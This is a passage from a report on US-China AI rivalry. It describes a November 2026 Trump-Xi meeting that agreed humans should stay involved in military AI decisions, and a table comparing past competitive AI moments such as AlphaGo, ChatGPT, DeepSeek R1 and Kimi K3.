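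In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in AI and promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that it needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

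The meeting produced one agreement, a commitment to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how fast developers can work. Bessent also said that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

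The two governments were at least willing to discuss shared dangers while one was visibly ahead. Exchanging testing methods could eventually help each side judge the other's progress, which any agreement to slow down would require. By late November 2026, though, neither had publicly offered to slow down if the other did.

### The cases compared

| Event | What rivals saw | Response | Other explanations |
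|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | A program that beat the best Go players | China published a national AI plan in July 2017 | AI was already a priority in 2015; the United States had published its own strategy |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A chatbot that the public wanted to use | Google moved staff, planned faster approvals and launched Bard | Google already had the technology; Microsoft threatened its search business |
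| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A cheap model close to the American leaders | OpenAI promised earlier releases and later issued downloadable models | Spending plans and chip controls predated R1; OpenAI already faced other open competitors |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking skills, with access limited to selected partners | Gloom among some Chinese commentators, calls for independence, a forecast of parity; tighter American control of releases | China already sought independence; Z.ai wanted to attract investors |
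| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A cheap Chinese model near the top of general rankings | American threats of bans and sanctions | Complaints about copying were older; new American models were already under way |
| Larger and costlier models from leading developers, 2023–25 | No single display; steady progress at rising cost | Inflection, Adept and 01.AI stopped competing at the frontier | Lack of money; large companies hired their staff; chips were scarce in China |
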